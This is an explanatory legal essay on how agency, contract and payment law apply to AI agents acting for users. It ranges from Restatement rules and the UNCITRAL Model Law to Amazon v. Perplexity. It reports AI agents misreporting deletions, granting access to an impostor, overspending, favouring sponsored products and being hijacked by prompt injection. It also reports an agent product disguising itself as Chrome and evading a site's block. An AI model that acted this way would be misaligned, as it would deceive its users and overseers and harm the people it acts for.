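# Is there a general legal principle for AI agents that act for people?

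## What it means to act for someone else in law

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little human direction at each step. It works through tools such as a web browser, a payment card or a company database. People and organisations use AI agents to shop, book travel, answer customers, screen job applicants and renew prescriptions. Courts have dealt for centuries with people who act for others, and most of the general rules they have made belong to agency law. Lawyers have not settled whether those rules, or any other single principle, also cover AI agents.

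*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) uses an ordinary errand to explain how much an assistant may decide alone. At three in the afternoon, an employer hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an address 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The Postal Service would deliver it overnight for $75, UPS for $100 and FedEx for $150. The assistant chooses FedEx. Because the employer named a goal and left the means open, the assistant could do whatever a reasonable person would have understood the employer to want. Given the hurry, that probably included using the most expensive courier. An assistant who paid out of pocket can claim the $150 back. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a similar errand with a $100 limit. In that case, an assistant who spends $150 has exceeded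 their authority and owes the employer the extra $50.

If the employer gives the same instruction, with the same limit, to an AI agent that can use the employer's card, and it too spends $150, nobody can bill the software for $50. A court applying American agency law would not consider what the software reasonably believed, because under that law a computer program cannot be anyone's agent. The employer, now the software's user, may have a claim against its provider, the company that offers it. That claim depends on the terms of service, which Desai and Riedl expect to disclaim perfect operation. In 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler reported a similar case, in which an AI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

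### The rules for human agents

American agency law comes mostly from state court decisions, and no single federal statute governs it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) condenses those decisions into numbered rules. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat the *Restatement* as authoritative.

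Under the Restatement's definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes a legal duty to act loyally in the principal's interest. Agency requires neither a contract nor payment, and with a few exceptions the principal can end it at any time by telling the agent. Agency is useful because the agent gains power to change the principal's legal position towards other people, for instance by committing the principal to a purchase. DeMott and Tan (2025), who summarise both English and American law, include this power in their definition. The "agent" in "AI agent" is a computer science term and carries no legal status.

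Authority determines how far a legal agent's power reaches. An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. Instructions always leave gaps, and implied authority is the part of actual authority that fills them. For example, an assistant can have implied authority to use FedEx even if the employer never mentioned it.

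Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. Suppose a hotel dismisses its buyer on Monday without telling its suppliers, and on Tuesday the buyer orders fifty chairs from one of them. The hotel has to take the chairs, even though the buyer no longer has actual authority, because the hotel had presented this person as its buyer for years and the supplier reasonably relied on that. The supplier's belief that the buyer has authority must come from something the principal, here the hotel, said or did, so an impostor cannot create authority by claiming to have it.

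Who is a party to the contract also depends on what the supplier knows. If the buyer names the hotel, the contract is between the hotel and the supplier. If the buyer hides the hotel's name, or lets the supplier think that no principal exists, the buyer becomes liable on the contract too. Desai and Riedl explain that this is because a seller who does not know who the principal is cannot judge whether the principal will pay, and relies on the buyer to pay instead.

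A legal agent owes the principal several duties, including loyalty, care and obedience. Under the duty of loyalty, the agent may not make secret profits. For example, an agent sent to buy a hundred widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. The agent also may not act for the other side or use the principal's confidential information for private ends, unless the principal consents after hearing all the material facts. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, and an agent with special skills must work to the standard of those skills. The duty of obedience requires the agent to stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions. An agent who breaches these duties may have to hand over profits, forfeit pay or pay damages.

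Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable to outsiders for a wrong, such as careless driving, that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For this purpose, an employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. The scope ends where the employee sets off on an independent course that serves no purpose of the employer's, so it covers a van driver who speeds to finish the day's deliveries but not one who takes the van to a party. Other countries differ on which relationships vicarious liability covers. Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) reports that Australia has confined it to true employment since the High Court's November 2024 decision in *Bird v DP*, while England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore extend it to relationships "akin to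 employment".

### Two maxims

Lawyers sometimes sum this up in a Latin maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means that whoever acts through another acts himself. American judges have described it as almost universal in agency law and have also applied it in criminal cases. The maxim is attractive for AI agents because, if the user acts through the software, it treats the user as having acted without requiring a theory of what the software is.

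The maxim contains no test for when one person has acted "through" another. A court uses the rules on apparent authority to decide whether the hotel ordered fifty chairs through a buyer it had dismissed. The court can apply the maxim only after answering that question, when it no longer needs the maxim. *The Use of Maxims in Jurisprudence* quotes a judge who made the same complaint about a different maxim: "it cannot be applied till the decision is made."

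Vicarious liability does not fit the maxim either. According to a summary by the Australian Government Solicitor (2024), the majority in *Bird v DP* held that vicarious liability in its proper sense attributes the wrongdoer's liability to the defendant, but not the wrongdoer's acts. The careless driver's employer is therefore liable, but the law does not treat the employer as having driven. The maxim is also false for some acts. Under the Restatement, an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as performance by the principal.

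The maxim on such limits is *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. Keyes's *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law* traces it to Bracton, the thirteenth-century English legal writer, who applied it both to the king's judges and to attorneys acting for clients. The reasoning was that the person giving the power had chosen the delegate for personal qualities, and a substitute would defeat that choice. The Restatement keeps a version of the rule, under which a legal agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

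Later courts also justified the rule as a protection for the people whom the power affects. In an 1842 English case, a statute for building a bridge required three trustees or their clerk to sign a notice calling for money. A clerk who worked for the trustees' clerks signed it instead. The court held the notice insufficient because people who must pay have a right to know that the proper authority is asking.

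Yet the maxim states only a presumption. Willis's classic 1943 article, *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, called it "at most a rule of construction", meaning an aid to reading a statute. A judge first reads the statute as if the word "personally" followed the name of whoever holds the power, then drops the word if the statute's language or purpose indicates otherwise. The presumption is strong when a principal picks an agent, and weak when a statute names a minister but everyone knows that subordinates will do the work. English courts allowed a food inspector to send someone else to buy a sample, since an inspector with many duties could not visit every shop, but did not allow the General Medical Council to delegate the disciplining of dentists to a committee.

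Willis also asked what counts as delegation, and this part of the article bears most directly on software. An authority has not delegated, however much help it takes, if it keeps enough control over each decision that it can be said to "direct its own mind" to it. A county council with power over cinema licences delegated when it barred every film that the British Board of Film Censors had not passed, but not when it added that it could waive the condition.

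Without some test of this kind, the maxim hardly applies to AI agents. It covers only a delegate passing work on to someone else, so it doesn't govern what people may do with their own business. And if a program is only a tool, an accountant who lets an AI agent prepare a client's tax return has not delegated the work to anyone, even if the accountant never looks at the result. That seems wrong if the client chose the accountant for the accountant's judgment.

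### What the rules assume about an agent

Agency law requires an agent who can agree to the job. Under the Restatement only a person can, though "person" includes companies, governments and anything else with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Almost any human may serve as an agent, and limited capacity affects only how far the agent personally takes on duties and liabilities. Computer programs do not qualify. The official commentary classes them with animals and inanimate objects as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, but it limits that classification with the words "at present". Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* treats those words as leaving room for change, arguing that systems able to cope with unforeseen situations have outgrown a rule written with simple tools in mind. Still, software lacks the necessary legal status, which a legislature could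 grant but better engineering will not provide.

These rules also assume that the agent has a mind. Actual authority depends on what the agent believes, the scope of employment depends partly on what the employee intends, and the duty to keep the principal informed depends on what the agent knows or has reason to know. Cheong and colleagues collect cases in which AI agents fell short. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names and told another user that the record was gone, but the names remained in its working session. Another gave administrator access to someone who had only copied the owner's display name.

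Failures of this sort may become rarer as models improve, and they do not settle whether software can believe anything. A court might not have to decide that question, because part of the test for authority is objective, and a judge could ask whether a reasonable assistant would have spent the $150. Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists already work on the same gap as value alignment, the problem of getting a system to respect wishes that its instructions leave out. But authority also fails if the agent did not actually believe that the principal wanted the act. A human assistant can testify about that belief, while an AI agent can produce a written chain of reasoning, which Cheong and colleagues stress is not a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

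The duty of care is a separate difficulty because applying it requires a population of comparable agents. Over decades, licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers' prices have established a working idea of what a competent broker or surgeon does. AI agents have benchmarks, but Cheong and colleagues note that these rank models without defining what conduct a court should consider good enough.

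Money is a simpler matter. A legal agent who overspends owes the difference, one who hides the principal is liable on the contract, and one who injures a stranger is personally liable even when acting within authority. Someone who deals with a human agent therefore often has two people to sue. An AI agent owns nothing and no court can enter judgment against it, so the injured person must find a human or a company to answer instead. (A human assistant may have no money either, but can at least be a defendant.)

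Finally, agency law depends on the agent having something to lose. Cheong and colleagues describe it as enforcing loyalty through the agent's self-interest: people behave because their income, reputation and freedom are at stake. Software has none of these. How much that matters is open to argument, since a provider can build limits into the tools. A payment card that refuses any charge above $100 would have prevented the overspending more reliably than the threat of a $50 debt. Similarly, Desai and Riedl argue that a human agent whom the law orders to keep the principal informed still has "great room to disobey", while software has little. Kolt (2026) is less hopeful, and doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. This disagreement is part of a wider scholarly dispute over whether agency law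 should apply to software at all.

Even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, its provider does. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that this risk is real. In tests of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human agent who made the $450 purchase for this reason would breach the duty of loyalty. The software owes no such duty, and the provider owes one only if some other rule imposes it.

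### How far AI agents have spread

There are few good figures on the use of AI agents. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), KPMG found that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI, and both figures describe 2025, so they are better evidence that use is growing than of how widespread it is.

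*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on what the products do. It surveys 30 prominent AI agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Companies advertise 12 of them for research and compiling information, 11 for automating business work such as personnel, sales and customer support, and 7 for operating websites and other on-screen interfaces to fill in forms, order goods and make bookings.

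In the same survey, Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to either users or third parties, that they are AI. Platforms for businesses generally leave disclosure to the businesses that use them. Seven products have published stable identifiers that websites can use to recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, which makes them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that websites can verify where they come from. The researchers relied on what companies publish and did not test how the products behave, so some products may disclose more than is documented.

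Agency law's rule against concealment gives a human agent a reason to reveal that a principal exists and who it is. When an AI agent places an order, the shop often knows who the user, the equivalent of the principal, is because the user's name is on the account. But it may not know that software chose the goods, which the rule was not aimed at. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser, is partly about whether a website may require software to disclose itself and shut out software that doesn't.

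### Three questions in one

A general principle for AI agents would have to settle three questions that agency law covers with separate rules. The first is who is bound by the act, such as whether the user must pay for the courier, the eggs or the fifty chairs. For human agents, this depends on actual and apparent authority. The second is who pays for harm, which for human agents depends on the rules of personal and vicarious liability. The third is which acts a person may delegate at all. The Restatement offers little on this beyond the rule that an agent's performance does not count if the act is not delegable. The list of non-delegable acts has to come from elsewhere, mostly from statutes and professional rules.

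The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The employer pays when the van driver hits a cyclist, even though the driver has not bound the employer to any contract. The dismissed buyer has bound the hotel to a contract, even though nobody has been hurt. A learner who sends a friend to take the driving test does not get a licence, even if the friend has the learner's full authority and drives faultlessly.

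## Contracts and payments made by software

Contract law has come closer than any other field to a general rule for AI agents, which is that people who use a program to make contracts are bound by the contracts it makes. Courts grew used to this idea with simple machines. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, starts with the example of a parking machine. The operator sets the price and terms in advance, the machine displays them, and the driver accepts by tapping a card. With airline pricing software, nobody at the airline knows the fare at the moment of sale, but the airline chose the formula, so a court can still find that the airline intended the result.

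A user may give an AI agent only a goal, with no formula to follow. The American legal scholar Lauren Scholz argues that vague instructions do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. Another scholar, Oliver, replies that anyone who sets up an AI program to contract for them is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Oliver's theory is simple, and judges applying it would not have to ask what the software believed. But it sets no limit on the terms that could bind the user, so lawmakers who accept the basic rule still have to decide which contracts the user may refuse.

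### The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can enact as written or adapt. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with an official guide to its ten articles (UNCITRAL, 2025).

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and there is no sign yet that any country has enacted this one. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. In May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still expected legislation to take time, because lawmakers probably have other priorities (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*). A slow start need not mean failure, since more than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which dates from 1996.

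Under Article 5 of the new Model Law, a court may not refuse to enforce an automated contract solely because no human reviewed what the system did. The definition of "automated system" covers any computer system that can act without a person's review or intervention, including ordinary shopping websites as well as AI agents.

Article 7 then determines whose act it was. Under paragraph 1, any procedure the parties have agreed on comes first. Two companies that trade regularly might have one in their contract, or both might have joined a platform whose rules contain one. Most people who send an AI agent to an unfamiliar shop have agreed on no such procedure, so paragraph 2 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. A judge may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its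 settings and who benefited, among other things. The person need not have known about each step. Someone who asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle is therefore normally the buyer, even though the provider designed the agent and runs it on its own servers.

Under paragraph 3, nobody escapes attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL reasons that attribution does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and that complaints about surprises belong under other rules, such as those on mistake. Paragraph 4 leaves the legal consequences of the action to other law as well. Attribution also does not establish that the user had the legal capacity to make a contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists capacity among the questions that every act of an AI agent raises. A child who places an order through an AI agent is still subject to the rules on children's contracts.

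This is harder on users than agency law is on principals. A principal has to honour a human buyer's excessive order only if the buyer had actual or apparent authority, and Article 7 requires neither. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, and nobody asks whether a tool had authority. (Agency law still applies if an employee operates the system for an employer.)

Article 8 softens the rule. The negotiators put it in square brackets, which mark it as optional for countries, after objections that it might interfere with domestic contract law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions must hold, so a surprised user still has to honour an order if the shop had no reason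 to notice anything odd. The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as the unpredictability of AI.

An American customer told a General Motors dealer's chatbot to treat every offer as irrevocable and then offered a dollar for a new car. The chatbot accepted. Under Article 8, the customer could not enforce the sale, because the dealer could not reasonably have expected the chatbot to accept and the customer obviously knew that.

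Most cases will be less obvious, partly because it is hard to say what a user should expect from an AI agent. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which agents searching for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum 10% of the time, and close to 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. A seller could argue that everyone now knows that agents overspend. The guide supports asking more narrowly whether the user could have expected the particular action in the circumstances of that deal. That seems the better reading, since otherwise each newly published error rate would narrow the exception. A more practical weakness is that the phrase "unless otherwise agreed" allows a seller to remove the exception in its standard terms, at least when it deals with other businesses.

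The Model Law is also deliberately limited. Article 10 prevents a party from using automation as an excuse for breaking a legal rule, but the Model Law does not specify those rules. It also does not affect any claim the user has against the provider, although the provider may be best able to prevent the error.

### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v B2C2*

The best-known dispute over a surprising automated contract ended in Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. B2C2, a customer, traded there through a program that offered ether for bitcoin at prices based on other orders on the platform. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, to be used if there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market price at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

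In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the platform off from outside price data, and most of the orders disappeared. B2C2's program switched to its fallback price. The fault also made it appear that some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, so software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, worth millions of dollars. At the market price it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

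Under Quoine's own terms, a filled order was irreversible, so Quoine had to show that the trades were not valid contracts. It argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 should not be allowed to profit from it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known and acted unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades while they were happening.

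The court held by four votes to one that the programmer's knowledge was what counted. Gilbert + Tobin explain that the programs were deterministic, so they did exactly what their programmers had set them up to do, and the court regarded them as "mere machines". It therefore asked whether B2C2's programmer had known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had meant to take advantage of that. The majority found that he had not. It also found that the buyers were not mistaken about a term of the contract. They had agreed to buy at the best available price, and had wrongly assumed that this would be near the market price.

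Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made little sense to ask what the programmer knew, because the program was finished before anything went wrong. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed any such trader would have seen at once that there had been a fundamental mistake, and that B2C2 therefore could not keep the bitcoin.

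The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. A user who asks an agent to buy a kettle has programmed nothing, and the engineers who trained the model do not know about the sale. UNCITRAL's negotiators considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, which would have let judges look at how the system was designed and used, but they left the question to judges. Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach because it covers what the other party ought to have known. The article might well have released the buyers from these trades, unless a court decided that Quoine's irreversibility clause was an agreement to exclude it.

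### The American and European versions

The United States has had a similar rule since 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. In the Act, an "electronic agent" is a program that deals with others without human review. The name is misleading, since the official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of their actions or saw the terms.

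Section 10 covers errors. Its drafters had in mind a person who types the wrong number into a company's website. Individuals can cancel a transaction if they made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

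The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section broadly, as letting people avoid purchases that an AI agent made without giving them a chance to correct an error. It suggests that providers use confirmation prompts and purchase limits to reduce the risk. The advice is sensible, but the section's wording does not fit that reading well. When a user's own agent misreads a correct instruction, the user has made no error, and the electronic agent that made the error was not the seller's. The user might argue that the agent belongs to the provider, which is "someone else". If that argument fails, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

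Another part of Section 10 may prove more useful. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents carry a verifiable chain of authority, which would serve as a digital version of such a procedure. A shop that received a credential capped at ten items would find it hard to claim it didn't know that an order for a thousand exceeded the limit. There is little sign that the Act will change soon. None of the seven committees in the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) is about electronic agents, although one will study who bears the losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers.

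In Europe, the most developed proposal for consumers is the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, adopted in April 2025 by members of the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics with no power to legislate. Article 6 requires suppliers of AI agents, which the rules call digital assistants, to keep consumers in control, for example by asking them to confirm a contract or giving them a chance to object. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, as it might through malfunction or overreach. In the institute's summary, this limit does not depend on whether the trader should have noticed the deviation. UNCITRAL's exception is narrow because it includes that condition.

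Sophia Tang of Wuhan University objected at the webinar that this may be unfair to traders, who did nothing to cause the assistant's behaviour. She also doubted that the institute had abandoned agency law by calling the assistant a tool, since its rules have agent-like features. Dirk Staudenmayer, an official at the European Commission, thought that some provisions went too far and could hold back innovation. Tang's point about traders is serious for a small shop that has already shipped the goods. The rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so the shop may be able to claim from the supplier instead, but that is less attractive than being paid for the order.

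Businesses can write their own rule into their contracts without waiting for legislators. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner have drafted terms for this purpose. The terms are a working draft for a joint project with UNCITRAL, and the European Law Institute has not approved them. The two professors acknowledge that "unexpected outcome" has no common definition, and they offer three. An action is unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract, if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or if it departs from the settings that the user chose. Suppose a hotel chain and a wholesaler agree that their agents may trade up to 500 lamps at a time, the hotel chain limits its agent to 50, and the agent orders 200. The order breaks the hotel chain's settings but not the contract's limit, so only the definition based on the user's settings clearly helps the hotel chain.

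The draft also has four versions of what happens after an unexpected action. In the simplest, the user does not have to honour the action. In another, the user is responsible for it unless the user gives prompt notice. A third requires the user to object and the two companies to review the action together, which gives the other side something close to a veto. The fourth lets the user reject or accept the action, again with prompt notice. This is generous to the user, who can keep unexpectedly good bargains and reject only the bad ones.

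### Ten lamps or a thousand

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy 10 lamps at $20 each. The agent orders 1,000 from an online shop, which charges the user's card $20,000. The user typed the number correctly, nobody at the shop saw the order, and the user and the shop had no earlier agreement about automated orders.

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the order for 1,000 lamps is the user's order, even though it surprised the user. If the country has not enacted Article 8, the user must rely on its contract law on mistakes. If it has, the user can probably show that an order a hundred times too large was not reasonably foreseeable. The result then depends on what the shop should have known. A wholesaler that ships a thousand lamps every day had no reason to suspect anything, so the user owes $20,000. A shop that sells to households and saw that a thousand lamps were going to a flat probably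 should have known. In that case, it cannot rely on the order, and the user owes nothing for the thousand lamps. Article 8 does not replace the order with one for ten.

The starting point is similar under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, since the agent can form the contract without anyone reviewing it. Section 10 would help a user who had accidentally typed 1,000 into the shop's own chatbot and had no chance to correct it. Here the user typed 10, so on the narrow reading the user needs the general law of mistake. American courts usually let a party out of a contract because of its own mistake only if it had not taken on the risk and either the other party had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The wholesaler would again have a good case for its $20,000. On the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, the user could cancel if nobody had offered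 a confirmation step, whatever kind of shop it was.

Under Article 22 of the European Law Institute's rules, a consumer would probably not have to pay either shop, because buying 1,000 lamps on an instruction to buy 10 clearly departs from what anyone would expect. A consumer who had seen "1,000 lamps, $20,000" on a confirmation screen and approved it would have a much weaker case. EU consumers can already withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay to return the lamps.

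So the same mistake can cost the user $20,000 or nothing, depending on the country, the shop and whether the user is a consumer. If the user does not pay, the shop may have to pay for shipping a thousand lamps to the user and back. The Model Law and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act do not specify whether the provider whose software misread "10" should reimburse either of them, and the AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, has no rule on such losses.

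### Was the card payment authorised?

A user who cannot escape the contract might ask the bank for the money back instead. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers by debit card or from a bank account. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50.

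An exception applies to transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. Under the official commentary on the regulation, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised. State of AI, a website, concludes that the exception may also apply when a consumer connects a debit card to an AI shopping platform and the AI makes a purchase the consumer did not intend.

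An AI agent is not a "person", but that probably does not make the $20,000 charge unauthorised. Either the consumer initiated the payment using the software as a tool, or the provider initiated it after the consumer had given it access to the card. Credit cards come under a different law, which also caps liability at $50, but it does not treat a charge as unauthorised if the person who made it had apparent authority.

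Hijacked agents are a harder case. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) describes prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides commands in material that the agent reads and can make it transfer money. An outsider has then caused the payment, and the consumer gets nothing for it. The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card through fraud or robbery. In a prompt injection attack, the thief only gains control of software that already has the card. A consumer has a good argument that this should make no difference, but the regulation was not written for such cases and the question is unsettled.

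Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer did not, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy ten lamps and it orders 1,000. If the consumer approved the charge in a banking app, they consented to it. If the agent paid with stored credentials, the consumer can argue that they never consented to this payment, and the bank can reply that they agreed in advance to whatever the agent charged. The directive makes such disputes less likely by requiring, for many online payments, a security check tied to a specific amount and payee. This check also makes it difficult for an agent to pay entirely on its own.

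The directive also helps with some payments that the consumer did authorise. For payments initiated through the seller, which include ordinary card purchases, the consumer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the consumer could reasonably have expected. This resembles Article 8 but does not require that the shop should have known. A refund does not cancel the contract, so a shop with a valid order could still sue for the price. Busch considers it an open question whether the existing rules on unauthorised payments adequately protect people who use AI agents.

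### Disclosure rules written for human readers

EU consumer law protects people largely by requiring sellers to give them information before they buy. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück who helped draft the European Law Institute's rules, argues that this approach assumes a human reads the information and then decides. When an AI agent chooses the product and places the order, the human may not read any of it.

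The rule on payment buttons shows how much can depend on this assumption. Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge that the order creates an obligation to pay, typically by clicking a button that says so. If the seller does not arrange this properly, the consumer is not bound by the order. Busch finds it unclear whether an AI agent can give the acknowledgement or whether the human must confirm separately. If only a human can give it, a consumer whose agent bought exactly the ten lamps requested might not have to pay for them, contrary to the general rule of contract law.

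Some agents operate a website much as a person would, so they can click the button. Others exchange structured messages with the shop's computers through a shared protocol, and never encounter a button, a prominent notice or the withdrawal function that EU law has recently required websites to provide. Busch argues that sellers cannot comply with rules about screens in these transactions. He suggests equivalents that work between machines, such as a standard command for withdrawing from a contract, and eventually protocols in which the required information and consent are mandatory steps.

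Critics have long complained that mandatory disclosure lists overwhelm human readers, but an AI agent can process far more text and pick out what matters to a particular buyer. Busch does not conclude that sellers should disclose less, since they could provide more detail in a machine-readable format. Cutting the lists because agents can look things up elsewhere would leave consumers dependent on how good their agent is. More detail would reduce that dependence but not remove it, because the agent still selects what to pass on, and its provider may earn money from some of the sellers. Busch therefore also wants providers to disclose commercial relationships that could influence a recommendation.

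The rules against manipulative design raise a similar problem. An AI agent is presumably immune to a message that tries to shame the customer into buying, and may be less susceptible to a countdown clock. But it can be misled by things no human would notice, such as tiny changes to an image that cause it to misidentify a product. Busch considers it plausible but unproven that agents resist manipulation better than people do, and notes that EU consumer law has no provision that protects the agents themselves. The European Law Institute's rules would add one by prohibiting businesses from designing websites in ways likely to impair a digital assistant's ability to perform its tasks.

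Busch urged the European Commission to use the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law it was preparing in mid-2026, to deal with the most urgent gaps, including the validity of contracts made through AI agents and the acknowledgement of payment. BEUC, the main European federation of consumer groups, also asked for clearer rules on AI contracting in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Busch accepts that detailed technical requirements can wait, since nobody knows which protocols will win and early rules could fit the wrong ones. But he argues that businesses and consumers already need answers to the basic questions of consent and validity.

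If the human makes decisions only when setting up the agent, consumer protection has to begin at setup too. Busch would keep the rules fairly light where a person reviews each purchase, and impose stricter design requirements where the agent buys alone. He suggests a mandatory circuit-breaker that would make the agent ask again before any purchase above a certain value. With a $500 threshold, the agent could have bought the ten lamps without asking again, but would have had to ask before ordering a thousand.

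## Shopping on a site that forbids agents: Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon does not allow AI agents into its customers' accounts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its built-in assistant enters those accounts anyway when a customer asks it to. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer hacking, and a similar California law. A trial court sided with Amazon in March 2026, but in August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sided with Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

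### Amazon's objections

Amazon gave its version of the early dispute in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter its lawyer sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing Amazon orders for customers through a small number of accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents off Amazon unless the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant shopping in customers' own accounts while Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the assistant, so Amazon blocked it by technical means. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

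Perplexity could not have ended the dispute just by labeling its assistant as an AI agent. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser to a website. But the terms also limit agents to the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. An assistant that followed them could have looked at kettles but not bought one from a customer's account.

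Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, separates three complaints in Amazon's lawsuit: Comet's security flaws endanger its users, customers miss out on Amazon's personalised shopping, and Comet passes itself off as Chrome. On security, Amazon's letter cites reports that attackers could hijack the assistant and that it fell for phishing scams. On shopping, Amazon says that the assistant may miss the best price and does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. The disguise makes both problems harder to deal with, because Amazon can't monitor or restrict an agent that it can't tell apart from a customer.

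Amazon wrote in its complaint that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon could have both its stated motive and the one Perplexity alleges, since pages that help customers discover products are also a good place to show them advertisements.

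### How the assistant shops

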